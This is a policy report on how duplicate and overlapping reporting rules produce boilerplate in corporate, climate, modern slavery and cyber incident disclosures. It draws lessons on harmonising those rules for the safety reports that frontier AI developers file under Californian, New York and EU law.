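One rule change gives a better idea of how much text duplicate reporting adds. Auditors at first had to write separate reports on a company's accounts and its internal controls, but from late 2007 they could combine the two. The median text on internal controls fell from about 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100, and it also fell at companies that had never reported a weakness. Other parts of the auditing standard changed at the same time, so combining the reports may not explain the whole drop. Readers probably lost little, since 87 percent of this text was boilerplate.

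Template language explains more than general tiredness does. The rules on internal controls largely dictate what companies and auditors state, and companies with high and low control risk added almost identical amounts of text on controls. The fair value rules left more room for judgement, and companies with many intangible assets, for which fair value matters most, added more than twice as much text on it as companies with few. Tiredness is a poor explanation for this difference because the same companies wrote both kinds of text for the same reports.

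Before the SEC made risk factor sections compulsory in 2005, companies with volatile share prices often described their risks voluntarily. Most of the growth in disclosure after the rule came from companies with stable share prices, which had less to report. Their text contained more boilerplate and fewer numbers. A disclosure requirement can therefore produce generic text simply because a company has little to report.

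Reports can contain boilerplate even when enforcement is not weak. The SEC reads these corporate reports and writes to companies about them. Hope and colleagues describe an SEC official telling Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, that one of its stated risks was "too broad and generic" and that it was not obvious why the risk would be unique to the company.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out as a cause of the increase. Dyer and colleagues still found all the trends after adjusting for each company's litigation risk, although missing data cut the sample almost in half. They also examined 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States and found almost no text on internal controls or risk factors, and no growth in either. This fits their view that American rules caused the increase, but the risk of being sued in American courts could also explain the difference.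 The amount of text jumped in the years the rules took effect, which supports the rules as the cause.

Lawsuits may do more to keep old text in place. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), cited by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, studied the warnings that protect companies from suits over their forecasts. They found that companies changed these warnings more when they faced a higher risk of being sued, but did not remove them when the risk fell.

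### When a repeated sentence changes

A reader might reasonably skip a report if two-thirds of it resembles last year's. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that investors skip such reports and lose money as a result. The paper compared each quarterly and annual report that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier.

One of their four measures, cosine similarity, treats a text as a list of word counts. It multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

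similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The result is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. In the researchers' example, adding "worldwide" before "demand" in "We expect demand to increase" leaves five shared words, so the similarity is 5 ÷ (√5 × √6), or 0.91. Changing the original sentence to "We expect weakness in sales" leaves only two shared words, and the similarity falls to 2 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.40. The measure ignores meaning, so two texts that differ only by a single "not" would also score as very similar.

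Cohen and colleagues calculated the return from buying shares in companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most. This strategy earned up to 7 percent a year after adjustment for the usual risks. It earned more than 22 percent when they looked only at changes in the risk factor section. Large changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcy.

Baxter International, a medical products company, shows how this worked. Its 10-K for 2008 warned of possible "additional charges" related to one of its infusion pumps. The next 10-K, filed in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned recalls 50 percent more often. The share price did not react. About two months later, newspapers reported first that American regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter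 was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20 percent in the two weeks around those stories.

Software rated the tone of 86 percent of the changes as negative. Cohen and colleagues think lawsuits may be part of the reason, because American shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. Legal risk can therefore make a company's warnings more informative.

The companies that repeated their text did better afterwards, which suggests that the old text was often still accurate. A company whose risks have not changed has good reason to describe them in the same words, and rewording the section every year would hide the changes that matter.

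Inattention seems to explain why prices took so long to react. Loughran and McDonald (2017), cited by Cohen and colleagues, found that investors download the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after filing. When more investors downloaded both years' reports together and could compare them, share prices reacted sooner and the later losses were smaller.

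Specific text also seems more useful to readers. Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more in the three days around a filing if its risk section was more specific. To check that they were not just picking out unusual companies, they tested each company's 2006 specificity score against share prices from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and the relationship disappeared. They also studied Morgan Stanley analysts, who have to publish a best and a worst case for each company. The gap between the two cases reliably predicted later surprises in the share price only for companies with more specific risk sections.

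Companies with more valuable commercial secrets wrote less specific risk sections, and the market reacted to specificity only among companies with less to protect. This may be because companies with valuable secrets are specific about things that do not matter much.

Specific text can also reassure people. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* describes experiments in which people were more willing to invest when a company was specific about what might cause a risk, because the risk then seemed more knowable. A detailed description of a danger could also reassure readers of a safety report, whether or not the company has the danger under control.

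### Cheap talk in climate reports

Climate reporting is closer to AI safety reporting because much of it began as pledges. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published voluntary recommendations on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. More than 2,000 companies and associations later endorsed them.

Bingler et al. (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, tested whether companies that endorsed the recommendations disclosed more. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to recognise text on climate risk and sort it into the four categories, then ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 supporters. In a summary, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold wrote that the amount of recommended information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020.

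Most of the increase concerned governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, supporters disclosed little about strategy or about metrics and targets, the two categories investors need to judge how exposed a company is. The researchers suspect that many companies had only rearranged existing information under the new headings, as some companies told interviewers they had done for the Hiroshima questionnaire.

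This pattern fits the incentive view, because a committee is less awkward to describe than a missed target. But calculating climate metrics also takes more work than describing a committee, so a staff shortage could produce the same gap.

Since 2016, France has required large financial institutions to report climate risks in detail. Bingler and colleagues found much fuller disclosure there than in the rest of their sample, especially on strategy and on metrics and targets. Other differences besides the requirement may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that companies elsewhere could have supplied the facts they left out.

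The same team's larger study, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured promises instead of topics. It covers 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by about 1,500 companies in the MSCI World share index. ClimateBERT picked out each company's climate commitments and marked those without specific, measurable content. The cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are vague:

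cheap talk = vague commitments ÷ all commitments

A company that made ten commitments, six of them vague, would score 0.6. The researchers report that commitments increased by nearly 20 percent over the decade and cheap talk by almost 80 percent. This would be thinning only if companies replaced specific promises with vague ones, but they may have added vague promises to the specific ones they already had.

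Bingler and colleagues then compared companies in three initiatives. The figures below come from their main analysis of the full period, which adjusts for country, sector and year.

| Initiative | How it works | Difference in the vague share of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| TCFD | The company publicly supports the recommendations | 3.5 percentage points higher |
| Science Based Targets initiative | A third party checks the company's emissions target | 0.9 points lower, which could be chance |
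| Climate Action 100+ | Investors press the company to act | 6.3 points lower |

The result for TCFD is the least certain. From 2017 to 2020, after the recommendations came out, the difference shrank to 2.1 points and could have been due to chance. The link with investor pressure held in both periods. But investors choose which companies to press, so some of those companies may already have been reporting more specifically.

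Because the analysis includes all three initiatives, it also gives a rough test of overlap. The three estimates together imply that a company in all three would have a vague share almost 4 points lower than a similar company in none. If joining more initiatives made companies vaguer, the company in all three should have the higher share. The result depends on what each initiative involves, and pressure from investors has a larger effect than a public endorsement.

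From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions faster, although the link does not appear over the whole decade. Companies that had attracted bad publicity about the environment also made a larger share of vague commitments. The researchers suggest that companies may use cheap talk to repair their reputations, which they might want to do regardless of how many forms they had to complete.

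### Modern slavery statements

A 2010 California law requires large retailers and manufacturers to describe their efforts against forced labour in their supply chains. The UK passed a similar law in 2015, Australia in 2018 and Canada in 2023. A multinational can easily fall under several of these laws, so the statements are well suited to studying copying.

The British, Australian and Canadian modern slavery laws overlap heavily. *AIMSCheck* (2025) compares their requirements, and all three cover a company's structure, business and supply chains. A company could accurately answer all three with the same paragraph, so repeating it in three statements would not show carelessness. The three governments have since produced a joint template. The Australian law is more explicit about corporate groups, since a company must also describe the risks at any entity it owns or controls.

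Measuring vagueness in these statements has proved difficult. Consider two invented sentences:

- "We have zero tolerance for modern slavery and expect our suppliers to share our values."
- "In 2025 we inspected 14 of our 60 garment suppliers in Bangladesh and found that two were withholding workers' passports."

Earlier studies of British statements used topic models like the one Dyer and colleagues applied to 10-Ks. Such a model might assign both sentences to the topic of suppliers. *AIMS.au* (2025) notes that this approach can track trends but cannot distinguish vague promises from real action. It also describes a project in which language models reached only about 75 percent accuracy on roughly 400 short statements, and did worse on longer texts and when they had more questions to answer. *AIMS.au* therefore provides a large collection of Australian statements annotated for training better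 software.

This research is weak evidence that overlapping laws caused copying. The way the laws are enforced could also explain it. As passed, the Californian, British and Australian laws set no fine for publishing a poor statement, while Canada's allows fines of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars.

Comparing one company's statements from before and after a second law applied to it would help separate the effect of overlap from that of weak enforcement. If its British statements were already bland when only Britain's law applied, overlap did not cause the blandness. If they became blander only after the Canadian law took effect, weak enforcement is unlikely to be the reason, because the company would then face a higher penalty than before.

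### What carries over to a dozen AI developers

The findings on rule design should apply best to frontier AI developers, since they depend on how a single company responds to a requirement. Companies wrote tailored text where a rule left room for judgement and the subject mattered to them, and boilerplate where the rule dictated the content or they had little to report. In the Hiroshima reports, for example, telecoms companies that build no frontier models wrote little about frontier dangers. A standard paragraph on loss of control from a company with only small models would be just as expected, and would not be evidence of fatigue.

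Commercial secrecy should also affect frontier AI developers' reports, and its effect may be stronger than among the companies Hope and colleagues studied. Fear of lawsuits may have a different effect, because the caution that leads companies to add warnings to a 10-K could lead developers to make fewer or vaguer promises in a safety framework.

The trading profits in *Lazy Prices* depended on thousands of reports that few people compared, whereas METR, the Future of Life Institute and Zhu have between them read almost every frontier framework. A dozen companies are also too few for statistical forecasts. A change in wording is less informative when much else changes too. Baxter's new wording stood out because its reports had been similar from year to year, but Anthropic changed most of its commitments in a single revision. A reader has to work out what each change means, and a similarity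 score will not help much with that.

Measures built for thousands of companies can also miss copying among a few. Dyer and colleagues count a phrase as boilerplate only if three-quarters of companies use it, which would be nine out of twelve developers, so the sentences that xAI's framework shares with OpenAI's would not count. With so few documents, comparing each pair directly is easy and more reliable.

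The climate results suggest that companies under close outside scrutiny tend to make more specific promises, which is encouraging for AI developers whose public documents are closely scrutinized. However, Climate Action 100+ represents shareholders, and most groups that grade AI frameworks lack that leverage over the companies. Developers also make confidential filings with the EU's AI Office and California, and these may have even fewer readers than an ordinary 10-K. If neglect leads to boilerplate, it is most likely to appear in these filings, where outsiders are least able to find it.

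## What harmonisation did to reports in other fields

Drug companies, governments, banks and retailers have had to report the same facts to several authorities, and officials have tried four ways to spare them the repetition.

| Design | Example | What is shared | What stays separate | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core with local annexes | Common Technical Document for medicines | Summaries and study reports | Local forms and labels | In use |
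| Shared core with local annexes | UN common core document | Background on the country | A report for each treaty | In use |
| Merged standards | International sustainability standards | Definitions and measures for investors | Reporting on a company's effects on others | In use; the EU has cut its own standards |
| Common form | FIRE format for financial incidents | Names and meanings of data items | Which items each authority requires | Published in 2025; a UK form based on it starts in March 2027 |
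| Common form | US rule on cyber incidents | One report for several agencies, where they agree | Other agencies' rules | Under White House review in November |
| Voluntary template | Modern slavery statements | Seven subject headings | Deadlines, approval and filing | Version 1, July 2025 |

The sponsors of these schemes usually promised less work. They seldom checked whether the reports became more or less informative.

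### Medicines and human rights treaties

In the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States had to submit much the same studies in three different arrangements. In 2000, regulators and drug companies agreed on a single arrangement, the Common Technical Document, through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation. An application has five modules:

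1. Local forms and the proposed label, which each regulator specifies for itself.
2. Summaries of the evidence.
3. How the company makes the medicine and tests its quality.
4. Reports of laboratory and animal studies.
5. Reports of trials in people.

A company can write most of modules 2 to 5 once and use them everywhere. The council's guideline on the document covers only how to organise results. Other guidelines and national rules determine which studies a medicine needs, so companies could not use the shared format to justify leaving one out.

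The format did cause confusion over one American requirement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants an analysis that combines the safety results from all of a medicine's trials. Module 2 has room for a summary of that analysis, and some applicants were unsure whether the summary was enough. In 2009 the FDA explained that it usually wasn't, and that the full analysis belonged in module 5.

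The FDA's reviewers need that detail because they often rerun a company's calculations using individual patients' results. The agency can also inspect the clinics that ran the trials, or refuse to review an incomplete application. A vague answer could therefore delay the product, so the company has a strong reason to be specific.

Evidence that the format saves work comes mainly from the companies and regulators that use it. Applications are largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily compare how detailed older and newer ones are.

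The United Nations tried a similar design for governments' human rights reports. A state that has ratified several of the nine main human rights treaties reports to a separate committee of experts on each. Every report used to need the same background on the country's population, constitution and courts. Under guidelines from 2006, a state puts this background in a common core document and writes a shorter report for each treaty.

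States continued to report late. Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, found in 2012 that states had submitted on time only 16 percent of the reports due in 2010 and 2011. The figure rose to about a third when reports up to a year late were counted.

The core document had removed the easiest part of the work, which was describing things that rarely change, such as the constitution. For each treaty, a government still had to collect statistics and explanations from several ministries. It also had little to lose by reporting late, because the committees can't fine a state and a government that reported promptly could still wait years for its review.

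Splitting the report also left governments with no fixed date for revising the core document, so the committees regularly have to request an update. In 2014 the UN General Assembly limited core documents to 42,400 words and most later treaty reports to 21,200, but a word limit does not make a report current or specific.

A later reform may have done more to improve the content of reports. Several committees now offer to send a state their questions first and accept the answers as its report. The government writes less background, and the committee gets answers on the subjects it plans to discuss. However, the usual statistics on treaty reporting count late and missing reports and don't measure how detailed the reports are.

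### Sustainability standards and the European cuts

By 2020, a large company could face four overlapping sets of sustainability questions. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) covered the company's effects on people and the environment. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) set measures for each industry that were meant for investors. CDP, a nonprofit, sent a yearly environmental questionnaire, and the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published recommendations for climate reporting.

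The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) took over SASB's standards in 2022 and published its own first two standards in June 2023. The TCFD disbanded that October. CDP kept its questionnaire but aligned its climate questions with the ISSB's climate standard.

The merger made the written requirements for climate reporting more demanding. The ISSB kept the TCFD's four headings but specified in more detail what to report under each, including emissions from a company's suppliers and from customers' use of its products. Governments decide whether to adopt the standards, and some have delayed or softened parts of them. The ISSB also relaxed some of the emissions requirements in December 2025, mainly for banks and insurers.

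GRI remained separate because its readers want different facts. The ISSB's standards cover matters that could affect a company's finances. If a factory pollutes a river and the company never has to pay for it, GRI's standards may be the only ones that require the company to report the pollution. Merging the standards on the ISSB's terms could have left that pollution out of the report.

The EU's own standards, adopted in 2023, serve both purposes and are much longer. In December 2025 EFRAG, the body that drafts them, advised cutting all of the voluntary datapoints and 61 percent of those that companies must report where relevant. A datapoint is a single item, such as an emissions figure or a description of a policy. A directive adopted in February 2026 also limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

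The 61 percent figure is a poor measure of what readers lost, because some of the cuts merged overlapping descriptions, which could make a report clearer. Readers probably lose more when whole companies no longer have to report. The European Commission's first proposal would have exempted about 80 percent of the companies covered, and the European Central Bank warned in May 2025 that this would leave gaps in the data used to assess financial risk. The EU also dropped its plans for industry-specific standards and for a stricter level of outside checking.

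The Commission expected the package that contained these cuts to save about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs. It had no comparable figure for the information lost. Many of the exempted companies had never published a report under the 2023 standards, so nobody can compare their reporting before and after the change.

### Cyber incidents in the United States

Duplicate forms do more harm in cyber incident reporting than in yearly reporting, because a hacked company must file its first reports while it is still trying to stop the attack. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a review of the federal rules on reporting cyber incidents, written with input from the leaders of 33 departments and agencies. The review counted 45 reporting requirements at 22 agencies (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber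 Incident Reporting Regimes*). *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) quotes DHS figures showing that those agencies used 13 forms and 10 websites, and that only three of them accepted another agency's form.

DHS made eight recommendations, including common definitions of a reportable incident and common deadlines. By May 2026 it had not reported any progress on them, according to *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. A forum of regulators that had informally explored ways to align their rules had been inactive since late 2024.

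GAO found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, 80 of which require companies to report something. Of these, 48 regulations from 27 agencies require incident reports. That is three more than DHS counted in 2023, but the two agencies counted differently, so the number may not have risen. In financial services, eight agencies have 15 regulations on incident reporting, though probably no firm is subject to all of them.

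The auditors call the requirements "potentially duplicative" because they compared the texts of regulations and did not examine the reports that companies filed. Companies might have to report the same facts or different ones under two regulations that both require incident reports. The study therefore shows how many rules could overlap, but not how many hours companies lose or whether their reports have become vaguer.

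The evidence on burden comes mostly from the companies themselves. Several participants in GAO's industry panels said that reporting to multiple agencies left them less time to respond to incidents or strengthen their defences. Representatives of three industries made similar complaints in another GAO report, according to *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026). This loss of time is the mechanism behind reporting fatigue, but the companies did not say that they had cut detail from their reports.

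The largest figure is a forecast from EEI (2025), which represents American electric companies. It told Congress that one member expected to file about 65,000 reports through 2033 under a proposed federal rule. If the rule had begun in 2026, that would have been more than 8,000 a year, or about 22 a day. At that rate, the definition of an incident would matter far more than the length of the form. The company would still file 22 reports a day if the form had half as many questions, but a higher threshold for what counts as an incident could remove most of them.

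That rule would carry out a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Companies that run critical infrastructure would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. The White House was still reviewing the final version on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

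CIRCIA could add another report or replace several existing ones. CISA has said it wants to accept a single submission for both regimes from financial firms that already file a substantially similar report elsewhere. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. But CISA can't rewrite other agencies' definitions. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a briefing for legislators, lists a common framework set by statute as one way to resolve differences between them.

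CISA has made its own form more detailed. Since 9 November 2026, the form has included questions on whether an attack involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and on what the attackers did, using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA wants to connect incidents that look unrelated when each victim describes them differently. A shared vocabulary can let a regulator request more detail. Private companies don't yet have to use the form, and Mascellino notes that CISA did not say whether the form would be used for CIRCIA reports.

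Healey argues that attempts to harmonise these rules will fail until governments decide what they need the reports for, because the purpose determines the deadline and the questions. An agency that warns other potential victims needs technical signs of the attack within hours, but a privacy regulator needs to know whose data the attackers took, which may take weeks to establish. A single form with one deadline would either reach the agency too late or reach the regulator with most of the answers missing.

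### Shared data items in finance

Financial regulators faced the same problem across borders. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates them internationally, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025 to make reporting less fragmented (FSB, 2025). FIRE covers cyberattacks and other failures, such as a payment system that stops working.

FIRE defines 87 items of information, 39 of them optional, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026). The items cover who is reporting, what happened, how much harm it did, and what caused it. Authorities can adopt all or part of the list and rename the fields.

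Suppose two authorities adopt the 48 core items, and one adds 10 optional items while the other adds 20 different ones. A bank that reports the same failure to both would fill in 58 fields for one and 68 for the other, or 126 in total. Because the 48 core items mean the same thing in both reports, the bank would have to establish only 78 facts, even though each authority keeps its own questions.

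This flexibility could also weaken the scheme, since two authorities could claim to use FIRE but have few items in common. The FSB reduced the number of items after a consultation that drew 16 responses, and made changes to address concerns about confidentiality and legal liability (FSB, 2025). It plans a workshop in 2027 to review how the format has worked.

Britain is the most detailed case so far. In March 2026 its financial regulators published final rules for a single incident form, aligned with FIRE. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, had first proposed that firms file three separate reports as an incident unfolded. Under the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026), a firm instead fills in one form and updates it. The first version is normally due within 24 hours and the final details within 30 working days of resolving the incident. A firm can submit the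 same report to the PRA and to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers.

The regulators removed some fields, made others optional and moved towards common definitions. Seven respondents wanted to report only failures that affected "important business services", a category that firms already use in their planning, but the PRA refused because a failure elsewhere could still threaten a firm or its policyholders.

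The regulators also agreed that firms need not report near misses, such as a fault that staff correct before any customer notices. The common definition saves work, but supervisors will not learn from the reports how often firms come close to failure. Gomez and colleagues found the same gap in the EU and Californian rules on AI incidents.

Regulators can also limit the burden by varying the detail they require by type of firm. About 90 percent of the firms that the FCA regulates on its own will file a shorter "standard" report, according to the *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*. The FCA can then ask the remaining firms for more detail without imposing the same questions on every small business.

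Nobody yet knows what the British form will cost. Several respondents thought the PRA's estimate was too low, and some said the EU's comparable rules had cost much more than that to implement. The PRA kept its method, which drew on past reporting costs and a random sample of firms, and noted that these respondents had supplied no new figures. The rules start on 18 March 2027, according to FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), so there are no reports to compare yet.

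### The EU's plan for one portal

The European Commission has proposed that companies report each cyber incident once, through a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". The portal would send the relevant parts of each notification to the right authorities. It would cover six laws, including those on data protection, network security and the resilience of financial firms, according to Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting*.

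The AI Act is not among the six. The technology industry's European association wants it included and argues that simplification "cannot stop at the portal" (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026).

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden made a more basic objection in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that a single entry point does not solve the problem of differing rules, according to a summary in member states' comments on the proposal, collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). If two laws define an incident differently, a company still has to apply both definitions before it knows what to enter.

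Several governments also feared that one portal holding reports from across Europe would be a security risk. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, proposed that ENISA run an information point instead. More than a dozen governments supported this, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. An information point could help a company find the right authority but, unlike the portal, it would not by itself reduce the number of reports.

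The dispute has been about cost, security and national control, but a portal could also affect what authorities learn. They lose no detail if each still receives every field that its own law requires. However, if legislators limit the portal to the questions that all six laws share, the data protection authority could lose facts that only it needs.

### One template for three modern slavery laws

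The British, Australian and Canadian governments took a lighter approach to modern slavery statements, publishing a voluntary template in July 2025 to help a company write one report for all three countries. Public Safety Canada's *International Reporting on Modern Slavery, Forced Labour and Child Labour* (2025) groups the legal requirements under seven headings: the company's structure and supply chains, its policies, its assessment of risks, its checks and remedies, staff training, how it judges its effectiveness, and anything else relevant.

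The three laws differ in wording and in how binding they are. In Australia and Canada, a company must cover the listed subjects. Under British law, a statement "may include" them. The template's basic tier, level 1, can therefore require more than a country's legal minimum. A company that followed it everywhere would probably improve its British statement.

Some level 1 items are specific enough for a reader to check. Companies should report how many modern slavery incidents they found, how many staff they trained, and what they do not know about their supply chains. They should also explain what has changed since the previous statement, which would discourage them from reusing last year's text. Level 2 adds items such as a complete list of known risks and the share of affected workers who received compensation or other help.

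Companies can ignore the template, because it did not change any of the three modern slavery laws. None of those laws requires a company to improve its practices from one year to the next, as Mondaq's *New joint reporting template released for modern slavery disclosures* points out. A company that already publishes a short, lawful statement therefore has little legal reason to write a better one.

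Companies that use the template still have to do most of the administrative work. Blakes' *Canada, the U.K. and Australia release joint modern slavery supply chain reporting* stresses that each country's own approval, filing and publication rules still apply. A company whose financial year ends on 31 December must submit its Canadian report by 31 May and its Australian statement by the end of June, so a joint report must be ready by the earlier date. The company also has to complete Canada's online questionnaire, which covers the same subjects as the report it uploads at the end.

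Standard answers are easier to count than prose, so that questionnaire is useful even though it looks redundant. Carters' *Fighting Forced Labour and Child Labour in Global Supply Chains* cites a figure of 91 percent for the share of Canadian reports stating that remedial steps did not apply because the company had found no forced or child labour. So many supply chains are unlikely to have been free of both. A template cannot make companies look for forced or child labour, and those that do not look will not find any. Enforcement in that reporting cycle still consisted mostly of raising awareness.

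The governments say they designed the template to reduce the administrative burden, but do not estimate how many hours it saves. The 91 percent figure describes reports from before companies could have made much use of the template, so it is evidence of the problem and not of the template's effect.

### Conditions for keeping detail

Shared definitions did more to remove duplication than shared headings or a shared portal. FIRE and the Common Technical Document let a company establish a fact once and reuse it because the recipients define it the same way. The American agencies do not yet agree on definitions, so a joint form would help them less than it appears to. The modern slavery template accommodates differing legal definitions by defining "risks" to include modern slavery, forced labour and child labour. This works for a general description, but a count of incidents could still mean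 different things in different countries.

Reports also kept their detail where someone needed it for a decision. FDA reviewers use the full trial data to decide whether to approve a medicine, and the PRA wants incident data to find weaknesses that several firms share. The FDA and the PRA each resisted a simplification that would have removed information they used. The European Central Bank wanted company data for similar reasons, but it could only advise legislators. To preserve detail, a reader therefore needs some power over the report's design as well as a use for the information.

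Outside checks matter most when an accurate report would embarrass the company. Drug regulators can inspect trial sites, so a company that leaves out a bad result risks being found out. Most statements about forced labour are not subject to an equivalent check. Adding questions to the modern slavery template would produce longer statements, but companies that had not inspected their suppliers would still have nothing to report.

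The clearest reductions in content came where officials set out to cut costs and measured success by the number of companies or datapoints removed, with the EU's sustainability cuts the main example. Cutting fields is not always harmful. The PRA considered what it would lose by narrowing the scope, and it shortened its form while keeping the wider range of incidents. A target for the number of datapoints doesn't account for such losses, because removing a duplicated description counts as much as removing a unique emissions figure.

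The British incident rules offer a good chance to measure both the burden of reporting and the content of reports. The PRA already receives notices of serious incidents under general rules that do not prescribe a standard form. After March 2027 it could compare a sample of those notices with the new reports, checking whether firms give the cause, the number of customers affected and the remedy. It could also ask the same firms how many hours each report took.

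## Proposals to harmonise frontier AI reporting

California already lets a developer put its transparency report inside a system card, so it does not have to write up the same facts twice. Most other ideas for harmonising frontier AI reporting are still proposals. Regulators could accept reports written for someone else, agree on a common document, ask more precise questions, or make companies list what they have changed in their safety frameworks. Congress could also replace the state laws with a federal one. Some of these changes would mainly save companies work rather than give readers more information, and others would do the opposite.

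### Accepting another regime's report

California's rule on system cards affects only where the required information appears. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer complies if it publishes the required facts "as part of a larger document", so a system card counts only if it includes them.

The act goes further on incident reports, where a federal rule can take the place of California's:

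1. The state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's.
2. A developer tells the office that it will follow the federal rule instead.
3. While the developer meets the federal rule, California treats it as meeting the state's. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks the state law.
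4. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

Federal guidance often carries no penalty of its own, but California could fine a large developer that chose to follow designated guidance and then failed to do so.

The federal rule doesn't have to require that incident reports go to California, so state officials could stop hearing about incidents directly. New York copied the clause but requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it (New York State Senate, 2026). Sending the copy takes a company almost no time and keeps state officials informed as well as federal ones.

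These clauses do not cover safety frameworks, transparency reports or foreign rules. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that signed the EU code as compliant with state rules, but the equivalence clause in the final act applies only to federal rules.

The EU does not automatically accept documents written for California or the G7. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory's model report may refer to other reports if the company has already given the information in them to the AI Office. A developer could therefore file its Californian system card with the office and cite it, but would have to add any required information the card lacked. The code also lets companies reuse earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate, and suggests that they may be able to rely on international standards that address the same subjects.

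A company that has not signed the code has more freedom over the format, but it must explain how its own measures satisfy the AI Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's. Meta, which declined to sign, could in principle submit its own framework with such a comparison. The reduction in work might not last, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

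The code lets a signatory deliver its full model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must first send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The delay does readers little harm, and because testing specialists are busiest around a release, three extra weeks might preserve more detail than a shorter form would.

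The OECD states in its register that taking part in Hiroshima reporting "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". It adds that its recognition of participants does not even certify that they follow the Hiroshima code. This will disappoint companies that hoped the report would reduce their national paperwork, but it is sensible because the OECD does not verify what companies write.

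### What New York gave up to match California

Two states whose laws require the same reports do not need to recognise each other's. New York took this approach when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original version only after lawmakers agreed to change it. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, shows what the state gained and lost.

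| Subject | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Not required | Every three months |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Yearly independent audit | Required, with a redacted report published | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
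| Protection for employees who report dangers | Dedicated section | None in this act |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York will receive more reports than it would have under the original act, but it gave up the auditor who would have checked whether companies complied and the limit on which models companies could release. Matching California does not explain the loss of the whistleblower section, since California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

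A bill in the New York State Senate would partly restore the audit by requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to report on their compliance with their own frameworks.

### One document with separate annexes

METR's example framework shows how one document could satisfy two regimes without a change to either law. Because the template marks the source of each passage, a company could find the text affected by a change in California's law without rereading the whole document. METR has put the template in the public domain.

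Text that is easy to copy could lead to more boilerplate. METR partly guards against this with bracketed instructions telling the company what to fill in, such as a justification for when it runs its tests. METR also tells developers that its sample risk tiers and their safeguards do not come from the EU code, and that the safeguards may not be sufficient. If a company copied these passages without doing its own analysis, it would have no good reason to trust the completed document.

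A developer could organise its reports on individual models in a similar way, with a common core and an annex for each regime that requires more.

| Part | Contents | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Model version, tests, results, thresholds, safeguards and outside evaluators | Public and all regulators |
| EU annex | Full test methods, sample answers, safety margins, manipulation risks and plans for the next six months | AI Office |
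| State annex | Risks from using the model inside the company | State regulators |
| Illinois annex, from 2028 | Audit of compliance | Illinois; redacted version for the public |

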